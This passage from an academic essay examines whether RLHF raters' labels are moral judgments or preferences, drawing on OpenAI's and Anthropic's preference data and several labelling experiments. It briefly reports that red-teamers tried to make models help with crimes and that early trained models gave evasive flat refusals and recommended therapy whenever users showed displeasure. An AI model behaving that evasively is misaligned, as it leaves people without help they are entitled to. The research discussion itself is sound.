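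This also counts against the strong form of the verdict reading. Some of OpenAI's standard has moral content, such as the requirement to treat people with kindness and respect. But the strong form also requires raters to apply the standard as a moral one, and a rater can apply it correctly just because it is their job.

Philosophers disagree about what a detached statement claims. McBride rejects reading the Catholic's advice as "If you intend to follow Orthodox Jewish law, you ought to do this," because people could then create obligations just by forming intentions. He applies the "ought" to the whole conditional instead: "You ought: if you intend to follow Orthodox Jewish law, to do this." The Orthodox Jew can satisfy this requirement by doing the act or by giving up the intention. McBride tests his proposal on someone who intends to be a serial killer. That person could be consistent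 by murdering people or by abandoning the plan, and the norm against murder determines which he should do.

In the advertising example, McBride's version would be that the rater ought, if she intends to follow OpenAI's instructions, to rank A first. She could also satisfy this requirement by refusing the task. The requirement doesn't settle whether a language model ought to write A. To show that it ought to, a developer would have to show that the instructions were good, and having more raters follow them correctly wouldn't help show that.

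*Moore's Paradox and Normative Detachment* objects that Raz's examples aren't normative statements. On this view, the "ought" is either relative to a set of norms or not normative in any sense, and the Catholic is only reporting what Rabbinical law requires. If so, a rater who prefers A is only reporting what OpenAI's instructions require. She can still be mistaken, so the label is a verdict, but it is even further from a moral judgment than on Raz's account.

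It is harder to say how closely raters' work in 2025 and 2026 resembles this. Coyne finds that technical reports often explain choices about raters and their instructions only in part, or not at all. Mercor, a company that recruits people for AI training work, recommends a similar arrangement in its undated guide *Writing great instructions*. Annotators and researchers report edge cases as they find them, and project leads at the vendor and the customer discuss each case and send back a decision. Mercor advises keeping these decisions in a spreadsheet, because new annotators struggle to catch up when the decisions exist only in a Slack channel.

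## Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data: raters left to define the words

OpenAI defined its criteria and screened raters for agreement with its researchers. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, didn't try to define "helpful" and "harmless", and mostly let raters interpret the words as they saw fit. They hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be about as valuable as a smaller, more thoroughly checked dataset. The models from that project are long out of date, but by early 2025 developers had used the data to train more than 240 models, according to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*.

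### The two tasks

Raters chatted with a language model, choosing between two responses at each of its turns and continuing the conversation from the one they chose. In the helpfulness task, they asked for help with anything that could be done in text, and chose the more helpful and honest response. In the harmlessness task, they did red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, by trying to get the model to use toxic language or assist with something like a bank robbery. Here they chose the more harmful response. The first two batches of data contained about 96,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. A third batch added 22,000, all for helpfulness.

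Most of the data came from workers in the United States on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and the rest from Upwork. At one stage, roughly 20 people had produced about 80 percent of the data. The researchers evaluated these people mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, guessing that good writers would also judge well. They didn't select anyone for agreement. When the researchers later checked about 320 comparisons, they agreed with the raters only about 63 percent of the time, which they called poor compared with similar projects.

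Anthropic did set some limits for the raters. It told them that lying isn't helpful, that the model should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests, and that they should be very suspicious of web links. It also said that helping someone in a difficult personal situation might involve empathy, while someone with a practical question just wants a concise answer. In a later message, it suggested that raters treat factual mistakes about important matters as harmful.

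In the helpfulness task, the rater was also the user. OpenAI's raters had to work out what a customer wanted, but Anthropic's raters wrote the requests themselves, and Anthropic told them to ask whether a response was a thoughtful, honest and reasonable attempt to help "me". Their choices are therefore closer to users' preferences, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues contrast with what raters typically report. A rater could still be wrong about whether an attempt was honest or reasonable, but a researcher who disagreed with her may not have known what she wanted.

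### Clicking on the worse response

Anthropic asked red-teamers for the more harmful response so that they could lead the model as far into bad behaviour as possible. To train for harmlessness, it then had to count the other response as the better one. If h stands for how harmful a response is, the Bradley-Terry formula for this task is

P(the rater clicks on A) = σ(h(A) − h(B)),

and the reward for harmlessness is r = −h. The minus sign comes from the instruction. A developer who had only the clicks, and took each one as a sign of liking, would train a model to help with bank robberies.

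This is good evidence for the verdict reading. A rater who clicks on the response that explains how to rob a bank is marking it as the worse of the two by a standard that Anthropic named, not reporting that she likes it.

Even if the rater wanted the more harmful response because her job was to make the model misbehave, her preference depended on a judgment about which response was more harmful. It is harder to rule out that she chose whichever response she disliked more. In that case, her choice would still record her taste, just as choosing the response she liked more would.

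Reward models trained mainly on one of Anthropic's two tasks did much worse than chance on the other, which suggests that raters didn't always favor the same kind of response. But the tasks differed in the requests as well as in the question raters were asked, so a single feeling of approval could still explain a rater's answers in both. She might feel good about a response that helps with a recipe and bad about one that helps with a robbery.

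In early versions of the project, Anthropic instead asked red-teamers to choose the least harmful response. Some found this confusing while they were trying to provoke harm, and they often made mistakes as a result. A rater's other aims can therefore interfere with her answer, even when she understands every word of the question.

Asking for the worse response also meant that the conversation always continued from it, so the data contained almost no examples of a sophisticated reply to a harmful request after the opening turn. A flat refusal was enough to score well. Some early models recommended therapy whenever users expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues would have liked the model to explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it.

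Anthropic's next paper on the subject, *Constitutional AI* (2022), traces the evasiveness to the raters, who had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. Their choice was defensible given the question they were asked, since an answer that avoids the subject seldom hurts anyone. But it wasn't what Anthropic wanted, so for the evaluations in that paper, it told raters to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. *Constitutional AI* cites this instruction to explain why a model trained only for helpfulness and one trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness didn't differ more in their harmlessness scores.

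### Three people read "helpful"

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her father has dementia and that she lives 200 miles away from him. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative will prefer a response that explains how the disease usually progresses. One who takes it to mean emotionally supportive will prefer a response that sympathizes and asks how she is coping, and one who takes it to mean actionable will prefer a list of three phone calls she should make this week. Anthropic's guidance about empathy and concise answers doesn't settle which response is most helpful, because her message describes both a personal difficulty and a practical one.

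These three meanings come from Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper that questions whether RLHF data reflect genuine preferences. They argue that when raters disagree for this reason, the disagreement comes from the measurement, and the raters' preferences may not differ at all. Each of the three raters could be right about the question she thought she was answering. Asking them again next month wouldn't expose the problem, since each would probably give the same answer. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing raters about how they understand a criterion, or testing statistically whether it works the same way in different groups. "Harmful" has the same problem, although it is a thick concept. Anthropic asked red-teamers to make the model say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful" things, and a response can be obnoxious without hurting anybody.

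People who share a concept may still apply different standards. Differences in strictness may not affect comparisons, because a teacher who rarely gives high marks may rank two essays the same way as a more generous colleague. Comparisons do reveal differences in how people weigh the parts of one concept. Two raters may agree that "helpful" means actionable, yet one prefers C because its three steps are easy to follow, and the other prefers a list of ten steps because it leaves less out. A developer who defined "helpful" as "actionable" would resolve the disagreement over A, B and C but not this one.

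Raters can also make errors. Anthropic's raters often preferred responses with web addresses that didn't work, despite the warning about links. If a rater chooses C because it gives a helpline number, and the helpline doesn't exist, she is mistaken by her own standard and would presumably change her answer if she found out. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) uses "error" only for an annotator's failure to follow instructions, and cites research showing that managers often treat all low agreement as error. By the paper's definition, a rater who takes "helpful" to mean supportive has made no error, because Anthropic had left the meaning largely to her.

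The people who made the choices may be the best placed to say why they disagreed. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, annotators reviewed and classified their own disagreements. They had originally given identical answers for between 34 and 82 percent of comments, depending on what they were labeling. After they corrected their errors and counted answers they accepted as equally correct as agreement, the figure was at least 72 percent for everything they labeled. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, usually because annotators had interpreted a comment differently, and they still recognized the other interpretation as valid. A rater choosing between two chatbot responses can't add that the other choice would have been equally correct, so many disagreements in comparison data may be less serious than they look.

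Some choices may not involve a standard at all. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that some disagreements between annotators in preference data over a response's style came mainly from individual taste. If a rater chooses response B only because she enjoys its warm tone, her choice doesn't support the view that ratings are verdicts, even if she was asked which response was more helpful.

### Raters' discretion when principles conflict

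*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* tries to measure how much discretion raters had in the harmlessness data. The idea comes from law, where judges need discretion when principles conflict or don't settle a case. Anthropic hadn't given its raters a list of principles, so the researchers used 21 from a later project, including "be helpful", "reject cruelty" and "protect free speech". For each of 2,354 pairs of responses, they asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which response followed each principle better, and allowed it to answer that neither did. They compared its answers with the single human label for each pair.

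The researchers counted a pair as a consensus if at least one principle favored a response and none favored the other, and as a conflict if principles favored different responses. In the remaining pairs, no principle favored either response. They also analyzed PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset, and found conflicts in roughly 15 to 20 percent of pairs across the two datasets. When principles conflicted in Anthropic's data, none won every time, but raters gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. They gave low priority to being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech.

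In one of these pairs, a user asks how to convince a friend that atheism is the way to go. One response asks how the user wants to persuade the friend, and GPT-4o judged it more helpful and obedient. The other asks whether it would help to consider how belief in God can be good for the friend, and GPT-4o judged it more balanced and less likely to cause harm. The dataset records the second as the human's preferred response. Since red-teamers clicked on the more harmful response, the rater must have clicked on the first, although it is hard to see much harm in it. She must also have marked more than the weakest strength of preference, because Anthropic left out comparisons marked that way. Perhaps she was protecting religious belief, or perhaps she thought that a chatbot shouldn't help anyone to persuade a friend. Either would be a moral judgment, but the dataset doesn't include her reason.

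When there was a consensus among the principles, the human label went against it 28.9 percent of the time. In PKU-SafeRLHF the figure was between 14 and 20 percent, depending on whether raters had judged safety, helpfulness or both. The researchers call such labels arbitrary, which seems too strong for Anthropic's raters, who had never seen the principles. A consensus can also rest on just one of the 21 principles. If that one is "be helpful", a rater who was asked about harm had no reason to follow it.

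The measure also depends heavily on GPT-4o. When the researchers asked GPT-4o just which response was better, it went against the consensus in only 0.65 percent of cases, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 9.3 percent. They attribute GPT-4o's low figure to the fact that it had judged the principles in the first place. Some of the 28.9 percent may therefore be cases where raters and GPT-4o understood a principle differently, and others may be mistakes. Each pair has only one label, so nobody can check whether a second rater would have made the same choice.

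A rater who uses discretion to weigh two principles against each other can still be making a moral judgment. Pairs on which no principle favored either response are harder to classify, because the rater may have relied on a standard missing from the list or only on taste.

### How to interpret 63 percent agreement

If p is the probability that each person finds the correct answer, the assumptions used earlier for InstructGPT give p² + (1 − p)² = 0.63, so p would be about 0.755. If the researchers were better judges, right 90 percent of the time, the raters would have been right about 66 percent of the time.

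Now suppose there are no correct answers, only tastes, and for every pair, 75.5 percent of people prefer one response and 24.5 percent prefer the other. Two people chosen at random will prefer the same response with probability 0.755² + 0.245², which is again 0.63. The formula is the same, but 0.755 is now the share of people with the more common taste instead of how often a person is right.

Differences in meaning could also produce the figure. If "helpful" had four equally common meanings and each rater applied her own without error, two raters would share a meaning in a quarter of cases and always agree in those. In the rest, they would agree only by chance, half the time. Their overall agreement would be 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 62.5 percent. A manager who saw this number might retrain the raters to be more careful, even though none of them had made a mistake.

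Agreement alone therefore can't show whether raters are recording moral judgments or preferences. Anthropic's hope for the wisdom of the crowd, however, assumes that there is a right answer. If three raters judge the same pair independently, each with a 75.5 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 85 percent of the time. If they are only reporting preferences, the majority will match the more common preference equally often, but that doesn't make the preference correct.

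Bai and colleagues found some sign of this effect. Their largest reward model, trained on many raters' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did. Individual mistakes may have cancelled out in training. But unusual tastes would cancel out too, leaving a model of the average taste, which the researchers might happen to share.

More detailed records could help. For *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), researchers recorded how annotators read the responses they compared, partly to distinguish differences of opinion from low confidence and poor work. Annotators often rejected a response without finishing it, but those who read less didn't disagree more. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, separates random variation from systematic variation. Careless mistakes should be scattered across a rater's work, but a rater who consistently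 chooses a warm tone may either like that tone or think "helpful" means supportive.

A developer could try to distinguish these two raters by telling both that "helpful" was supposed to mean actionable, then asking whether they had answered correctly. The rater who had been applying a different concept should want to revise some of her choices, while the one who had been reporting what she liked could reply that she still likes the responses she chose.

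## An experiment on labels: describing an item versus judging whether it breaks a rule

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) asked two groups of people different questions about the same photographs and online comments. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reported doing this with chatbot responses, so their data can't show how much the question affected the raters' answers.

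### Two questions about the same dog

The researchers invented four codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code on which dogs may live in an apartment building, and guidelines for comments in a discussion forum. Each code prohibited three features, and any one of them was a violation. A dog broke the pet code if it was large, poorly groomed, or aggressive-looking. A meal broke the school's policy if it had a lot of sugar, a lot of fried food, or less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables.

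For each code, the researchers collected 2,000 items and, for each item, 20 labels under each of two conditions. In the descriptive condition, people looked at a dog and said whether it had each of the three features. They didn't know about the code. The researchers applied it afterwards, counting a violation whenever someone had marked at least one feature. In the normative condition, people read the code and said whether the dog violated it, then marked the features that justified their answer. The researchers recruited 3,373 people through Mechanical Turk, and nobody worked under more than one condition for the same code.

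Under all four codes, people who judged violations directly found fewer of them than the descriptive labels implied. The two methods ought to give the same result, since a large dog breaks a rule against large dogs. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothes and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The share of individual items with a statistically significant difference ranged from 3.5 percent for comments to 37.8 percent for meals. Among the more debatable meals, where at least 20 percent of the descriptive labels disagreed with the rest, the share was 63 percent.

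This supports premise 2 of the argument for the verdict reading, that sincere and competent raters apply the concept in the question. The San Francisco museum visitors gave much the same ranking whichever question they answered. Here, people looked at the same dogs with the same three criteria in front of them, but their reports changed when they were asked about violations. The most likely reason is that they were thinking about whether the dog broke the rule, not only whether it was large.

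However, neither question was purely factual. "Aggressive" and "poorly groomed" already partly evaluate the dog, and Balagopalan and colleagues accept that many of their features have no objectively correct answer. Deciding which of two responses is more harmful may be closer to describing the dogs than to judging whether they broke the code, because the rater applies a partly evaluative word without deciding whether anyone broke a rule.

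### Why people found fewer violations

One possible explanation is that people in the descriptive condition had three chances to produce a violation by mistake. Someone who wrongly marks each feature 5 percent of the time will, if the mistakes are independent, produce a violation for about 14 percent (1 − 0.95³) of the dogs that have none of the features. That alone could account for much of the gap. But people in the normative condition also marked 11 of the 12 individual features in the four codes less often, which this explanation doesn't predict.

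The evidence from single features isn't entirely independent of the violation judgments, because people marked the features as reasons for a judgment they had just made. Someone who had said "no violation" might have left the boxes empty to be consistent. In a subsample, people assessed the features before judging whether there was a violation, and the order made no significant difference to how many violations they found.

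People who read the dress code also knew that the clothes were for an office or school, so they might have had a different idea of "high skin exposure" from people who imagined a night out. To test this, the researchers added a third condition, in which people learned the setting before describing the features. For meals and dogs, knowing the setting didn't significantly change the descriptive labels on average. A significant gap between describing and judging remained under all four codes. For comments, the share of items with a significant difference rose from about 4 to 10 percent. Asking whether an item complied with a code, instead of whether it violated one, didn't significantly change the answers.

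Leniency is harder to treat as a rival explanation, because giving someone the benefit of the doubt may be part of judging a violation. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people attach different costs to their mistakes. A wrong description only gets the world wrong, but a wrong finding of a violation might harm somebody. Suppose a person thinks that a dog counts as large with probability p. Let a be the cost of wrongly declaring a violation and b the cost of missing one. Declaring a violation has the lower expected cost when

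(1 − p)a < pb, that is, when p > a / (a + b).

If a wrongful finding and a missed violation are equally bad, she should declare a violation whenever p is above one half. If a wrongful finding is twice as bad, p has to be above two thirds. Someone who is 60 percent sure that a dog is large can therefore reasonably say both that it is large and that it doesn't break the rule against large dogs.

If this is right, people did use the concept of a violation, and they had its consequences in mind. But the researchers offer it only as an interpretation, and it doesn't obviously fit the differences between the codes. The gap was smallest for clothes and comments, where finding a violation would count against the person in the picture or the person who wrote the comment. It was larger for meals, even though a meal can't be treated unfairly. Perhaps sugar is hard to see in a photograph, so people were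 less certain and gave the benefit of the doubt more often. Some people may also have thought a ban on large dogs was silly and been willing to enforce it only against an enormous one. Their labels would then slightly reflect their own opinion of the rule.

### Models that judge too harshly

Balagopalan and colleagues then trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label and compared their predictions on new items with people's direct judgments of violation. The classifiers trained on descriptions were less accurate and predicted too many violations. Training on descriptions reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20 to 40 percent of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95 percent of the data. The effect might be smaller in an ordinary collection of photographs, because the researchers chose items that arguably had at least one of the prohibited features.

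A developer who trains a chatbot makes a similar inference if he takes a rater's label "this response is harmful" to mean "the model shouldn't give this response". The rater might have been more forgiving if he had asked her directly whether the model did wrong.

### Changing the question about two paths

Comparisons might not reveal leniency, because a strict judge and a lenient one can rank items in the same order. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested comparisons directly, using a simple game.

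A delivery van moves around a grid. Most moves lose a point, collecting a coin earns one, reaching the destination earns 50 and hitting a sheep loses 50. Participants learned these rules and then compared pairs of short paths, usually three moves long. They could sensibly judge the paths by at least two standards. One is the score so far, which researchers call partial return. The other is the quality of the decisions, which researchers measure by regret, or how far a path falls short of the best the van could have done. If path A collects a coin but leads away from the destination, and path B collects nothing but heads straight for it, A has the higher score so far but B shows better decisions.

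The researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer?", another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In two other experiments, they trained people to use one of the standards or displayed the relevant numbers beside each path. The table gives the percentage of choices that matched each standard, first for a comparison group without the change, then for the group with it.

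| What the researchers changed | Score so far | Quality of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 54.8 → 65.2 | 69.9 → 68.7 |
| Training, with a matching question | 53.7 → 75.5 | 68.8 → 75.4 |
| Numbers on the screen | 48.6 → 75.3 | 55.9 → 75.8 |

Asking about immediate outcomes made participants more likely to choose based on the score so far. Asking about decision-making made no significant difference, perhaps because people asked what they preferred were already judging the decisions about 70 percent of the time. This counts against the assumption that the word "prefer" elicits a taste. Participants who knew how the game worked had little reason to like one path more than another, except that it was better play.

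The evidence on wording is thin, though. The researchers excluded 33 of 60 people for poor understanding or inattention, which left nine in each group. The statistical tests treated every choice as a separate observation, although each person made about 50 choices. In a later version of the game with an element of chance, neither new question significantly shifted choices towards the standard the researchers intended, and one shifted them towards a different standard.

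Training had a larger effect. Ten people in each group learned to calculate one of the two quantities, practised with feedback, and then answered a question that named it, such as which path had the highest score so far. Afterwards the researchers asked how often they agreed that the better path was always the one their training favored, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for people who had learned to judge decisions and 4.2 for those who had learned to go by the score so far. Both groups still followed their training about three quarters of the time. People can evidently apply a standard they only half accept, like the rater who ranks the payday-loan advertisement first because OpenAI's instructions require it.

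People trained to go by the score so far still did so when the researchers moved them to a different game, about a spaceship. Their choices matched that score 86 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for people without the training. Training people to judge decisions had no measurable effect on their choices in the new game, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that this training had tired them out.

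The experiment with numbers on the screen is the most troubling for developers who rely on the wording of their questions. Everyone, in groups of about 40, answered the same question, "Which shows better behavior?", and nobody told them to use the numbers. People who saw each path's score so far tended to treat the higher score as better, while people who saw how much each path had sacrificed tended to favor the smaller sacrifice. "Better behavior" didn't specify a standard, much as Geach's argument would suggest, and people took one from the numbers they saw.

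These results apply to chatbots mainly by analogy. When a rater compares single responses, as in most language model training, the two standards largely coincide.

### What raters expect the system to do next

A rater's choice may also depend on how competent she thinks the system is. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can take a short road along the edge of a cliff or a longer one far from it. In the recording, the car drives the cliff road perfectly. But if the rater rewards this and the trained car drives less skillfully, it may go over the edge.

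They also give a simpler case, in which a system can make either a safe move worth nothing or a risky move that will win 10 points or lose 10. If a rater thinks the risky move will lose with probability q, it is worth 10(1 − q) − 10q, or 10 − 20q, to her. That is 4 if q is 0.3 and −4 if q is 0.7. Two raters with these estimates want the same thing but will tend to choose opposite moves. A developer who reads their choices as values would wrongly conclude that their values differ.

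Dandekar and colleagues tested whether real people choose this way in a study of 259 participants, using videos from a driving simulator. One group first watched a car drive safely and overtake a slower vehicle. Another watched the car drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, all showing legal driving. In each pair, one car drove faster and the other more cautiously, for example by staying behind a slow vehicle. The researchers told participants that their choices would help improve a self-driving car.

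After excluding people who failed attention checks and balancing the groups, the researchers analyzed 46 people in each group. Those who had seen the crash favored the cautious clips more than those who had seen the safe driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we draw one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who saw the crash will be more cautious than the other 31 percentage points more often than less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

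The crash may have lowered people's opinion of the car, and their written comments about its driving suggest it did. It may also have put them in a nervous mood, which would make anyone like slow driving more. The researchers used only answers given with extreme confidence, so the groups may have been confident about different pairs.

If beliefs about ability do explain the result, they complicate the verdict reading but don't refute it. A person who chooses the cautious clip may think overtaking was better driving but a worse example for this car to learn from. Similarly, a rater who has often seen a chatbot invent drug doses might choose a vague answer over a precise and correct one. Her choice would be a verdict, and she could give a good reason for it, but it wouldn't mean the vague answer was the better answer.

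### Rules about dogs and rules about right and wrong

None of these experiments required a moral judgment. A dog's size isn't a moral fault, and people can see which path earns a delivery van a higher score without caring about the score. The results show that people's answers depend on the question, their training and what they believe about the system. They don't show that raters adopt a moral standard when they compare two chatbot responses in their everyday work, even when the question contains a word like "better".

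Some developers steer raters away from a moral standard. The criteria in *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a project on models that handle both images and text, base helpfulness scores only on how well a response meets the user's needs, leaving out safety concerns and moral responsibility. "Helpfulness" is an evaluative word, but its standard here is deliberately non-moral. Other researchers don't name a standard. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose the answer they would prefer to receive. When ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later, they favored the same answer in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. The changed answers can't be called mistakes on the basis of that question alone, because a person's preferences may change in three days.

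Outsiders often can't find out which kind of question a company asked. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) examined OpenAI's public documents on alignment from 2017 onwards and concluded that companies don't disclose enough about RLHF for others to evaluate whose values their systems reflect. Researchers who control the question can make the distinction between preferences and moral judgments explicit, for instance by asking people separately which response they would want for themselves and which would be best for the world.

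## OpenAI's public input study: ranking responses for oneself and for the world

OpenAI has put both questions to members of the public. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, each of whom reviewed five to 20 prompts. Participants had to be able to read English, and about a third lived in the United States. OpenAI wrote the prompts on subjects where people might disagree about the ideal answer, such as immigration and diet. For each prompt, it prepared four responses, three meant to represent different opinions about how best to answer and one from GPT-4o.

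In January 2026 OpenAI released a fuller version of the data, with criteria that the raters had scored or written. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) explain in *CoVal* how they collected and tested these criteria. The rankings cover 1,078 prompts and 18,384 assessments, where an assessment is everything one rater recorded about one prompt.

### What OpenAI asked

A rater first marked any response she found unacceptable and explained why. She then ranked all four responses by her "own personal values and preferences", as OpenAI's documentation puts it, and ranked them again by what would be "best for the world overall". She had to explain each ranking in writing.

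OpenAI also asked each participant how important it was to answer the prompt well, how likely she would be to ask such a question, and whether it had one correct answer. For the last question, she could choose "There is a single correct answer to this prompt" or "The correct answer depends on a person's values or culture". She could also say that it depended on something else, such as the time or the weather, or that she was unsure. She then scored some criteria for a good response and could add her own. Participants took a median of about 22 minutes per prompt.

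The first ranking question mentions values, so it covers more than taste. A vegetarian who ranks responses by her personal values will probably take her views about animals into account, which makes her ranking close to an all-things-considered preference. The documentation nevertheless contrasts the world ranking with "personal taste", as if the first ranking had asked only for that. If a rater's two rankings match, it may be partly because OpenAI asked her nearly the same thing twice.

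### Fourteen people rank four answers about beef

One prompt asks whether people should stop eating beef. Response A covers environmental, health, ethical and cultural considerations and calls the decision personal. B treats eating beef as a right and opposes any outside pressure. C defends beef as part of many cultures' heritage. D tells people to stop, on the grounds that cows are sentient and intelligent.

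Of the 14 people who assessed these responses, eight gave the same ranking for themselves and for the world. Four others gave rankings that differed only in ties, and another kept B first but moved A up from last. The remaining rater put C first personally but A first for the world, and moved D from last to second despite having marked it unacceptable.

Raters seldom explained their personal rankings by what they liked. By a generous count, 13 of the 14 appealed to balance, bias, fairness or people's freedom to decide for themselves. One called B the most fair, another found D preachy, and a third thought it wrong to make people give up food they love. Nobody gave enjoying beef as a reason, though one rater objected to receiving orders from a model, which may be partly a matter of taste.

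These people were evidently giving verdicts, even though OpenAI had asked about their preferences. Some of the verdicts seem moral. A rater who complains that D disregards people's freedom is making a familiar moral criticism. An appeal to balance is harder to classify, since an editor might require balance in an encyclopedia article without thinking that a one-sided article wrongs anyone.

The choice of responses may have encouraged raters to give these reasons. Three of the four responses were meant to represent different opinions, so raters would naturally notice which ones took sides. Four equally balanced responses that differed in warmth or length might have brought out more of the raters' tastes. OpenAI had also just asked raters to look for unacceptable responses, and before the study it had given them a short quiz on writing objective criteria.

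The same 14 people assessed the next three prompts in the dataset. The table shows how many gave identical rankings for themselves and for the world, how many had a single favorite in each ranking but not the same one, and how many chose each of two answers about correctness.

| Prompt | Identical rankings | Different favorite | "Depends on a person's values or culture" | "Single correct answer" |
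|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should people stop eating beef? | 8 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Are illegal immigrants taking citizens' jobs? | 6 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| How can an engineering forum discourage women? | 8 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Write a scene in which a villain uses an ethnic slur | 8 | 1 | 8 | 1 |

Of the 56 pairs of rankings, 30 were identical, and the rater switched from one clear favorite to another in only eight. These counts are an illustration, not an estimate for the whole dataset. OpenAI did not report how often the rankings matched in either of its two posts.

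The immigration prompt has the clearest case of a rater separating the two questions. The rater who had moved D up in the beef ranking personally preferred a response that began with a plain "no", explaining that it was direct "and I like that". For the world, the same person judged a response that didn't take sides to be better, because the effect of immigration on jobs differs from place to place. If OpenAI had collected only the personal ranking, without the reason, a developer could easily have read this taste for directness as an opinion about immigration.

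### Why the two rankings often match

One explanation is that people judge responses by a standard even when asked what they prefer. A rater who thinks a chatbot shouldn't push an agenda will mark down a preachy response in both rankings. The reasons people gave for their rankings on beef support this explanation.

Another possible explanation is that people copied their first answer. Raters always ranked the responses for the world second, after they had ranked them for themselves and justified that ranking in writing. One rater gave the same reason word for word for both rankings on three of the four prompts, and nearly the same reason on the fourth. On the beef prompt, though, six of the eight people with identical rankings wrote a new reason for the second one. That doesn't rule out copying, since a person can repeat a ranking and then think of a new reason for it.

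Individual habits seem to matter. Four of the 14 raters gave identical rankings on all four prompts, and three never did. If every pair of rankings had independently had the same chance of matching, 30 in 56, we would expect only about two raters to be so consistent in either direction:

14 × [(30/56)⁴ + (26/56)⁴] ≈ 1.8.

There were seven. This could mean that some people routinely copied one ranking to the other, but some may also hold the settled view that they should want for themselves the response that would be best for everybody.

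Raters can also have a good reason, in the responses themselves, to give identical rankings. On the prompt about the engineering forum, three raters tied all four responses both times. Two of them objected in both rankings that every response encouraged sexism or the exclusion of women, so all they could have copied from one ranking to the other was their judgment that the four were equally bad.

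OpenAI could test for copying by having some raters rank the responses for the world first. If copying was common, these raters' personal rankings would move towards their rankings for the world. Asking separate groups would be better still, as Balagopalan and colleagues did when they had some people describe dogs and others judge violations of a pet code.

Copying would make the second ranking uninformative, but it wouldn't discredit the reasons people gave for the first. A more serious worry is that raters knew someone would read those reasons. A person who finds D irritating may look for a respectable objection and decide that D is biased. Her stated reason would be sincere enough, but her irritation would have produced the ranking.

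People may also leave out reasons that matter to them. For *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026), five computer science graduate students each chose a prompt from the CoVal data and spent about ten minutes ranking its four responses. The researchers later had them work through the separate decisions that go into an answer. One student then realized how much it mattered to avoid making the model seem human, which hadn't come up during the ranking. The study doesn't show how common this is, because it had only five participants, who probably already had views on AI alignment. But if a ranking leaves out some of what the person who made it cares about, it is poor evidence of a settled moral view.

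Not everyone interpreted "best for the world" as a moral question, either. On the slur prompt, one rater personally preferred the scene with the cruellest villain but ranked a fuller scene first for the world, because most people would like it more. On the immigration prompt, another rater thought that "the world would agree" with the choice. These raters were predicting what would be popular, which differs from having an ethical preference in Harsanyi's sense because a popular response can still be bad for people. Ghafouri and colleagues' advice to ask raters how they understand a criterion applies here too.

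### What it means for an answer to depend on values

Across the whole dataset, raters said in 47 percent of assessments that the correct answer depends on values or culture, and in 29 percent that there is a single correct answer. They were unsure in 16 percent, and in the remaining 8 percent they said the answer depends on something else. By saying so often that the answer depends on values or culture, raters may seem to have admitted that they were only reporting preferences.

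However, a rater can think that the answer to a question depends on values and still think that a chatbot answered it badly. Several raters objected to response D because it lectured about eating beef, which they thought people should decide for themselves. Of the ten people who said that the correct answer about beef depends on values or culture, seven marked D unacceptable.

Some raters may instead have meant that the best response varies with culture. Their rankings could still be judgments rather than preferences. Good table manners differ between Japan and France, but a visitor to either country can get them wrong. But if the right answer differs between Kenya and the Netherlands, pooling the two countries' rankings won't correct anyone's mistakes, and the result will depend partly on how many people OpenAI recruited in each.

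On a third interpretation, "depends on values" means that there is no right answer. This would be a serious problem for the verdict reading, but it doesn't fit well with what many of these raters did. On the engineering forum prompt, five people marked all four responses unacceptable, and four of the five also said that the correct answer depends on a person's values or culture. One of those four wrote that the responses violated ethical standards, which would be odd if they saw the question as a matter of taste. Perhaps some raters chose the "depends on values" option to be polite to people who disagree with them, or without thinking much about it.

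The same prompt shows why the "unacceptable" marks were useful. The rater who cited ethical standards still put D first in both rankings, as the least openly sexist of four bad responses. A reward model trained on this ranking would learn that D is better than the others, but not that the rater thought none of them should have been given.

Written reasons can also expose mistakes. On the immigration prompt, one rater ranked B first for explaining that immigrants apply for jobs and provide the necessary documents. B contains no such explanation, and the rater had already marked it unacceptable. The rater may have confused two responses or misread one. In either case, the ranking is wrong by the rater's own stated reason, and the ranking alone would not have shown this. Another rater marked all four beef responses unacceptable because "we all deserve good things". Such cases are evidence against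 the premise that raters answer competently, but it would take many more to show that most raters don't.

### Predicting rankings from written criteria

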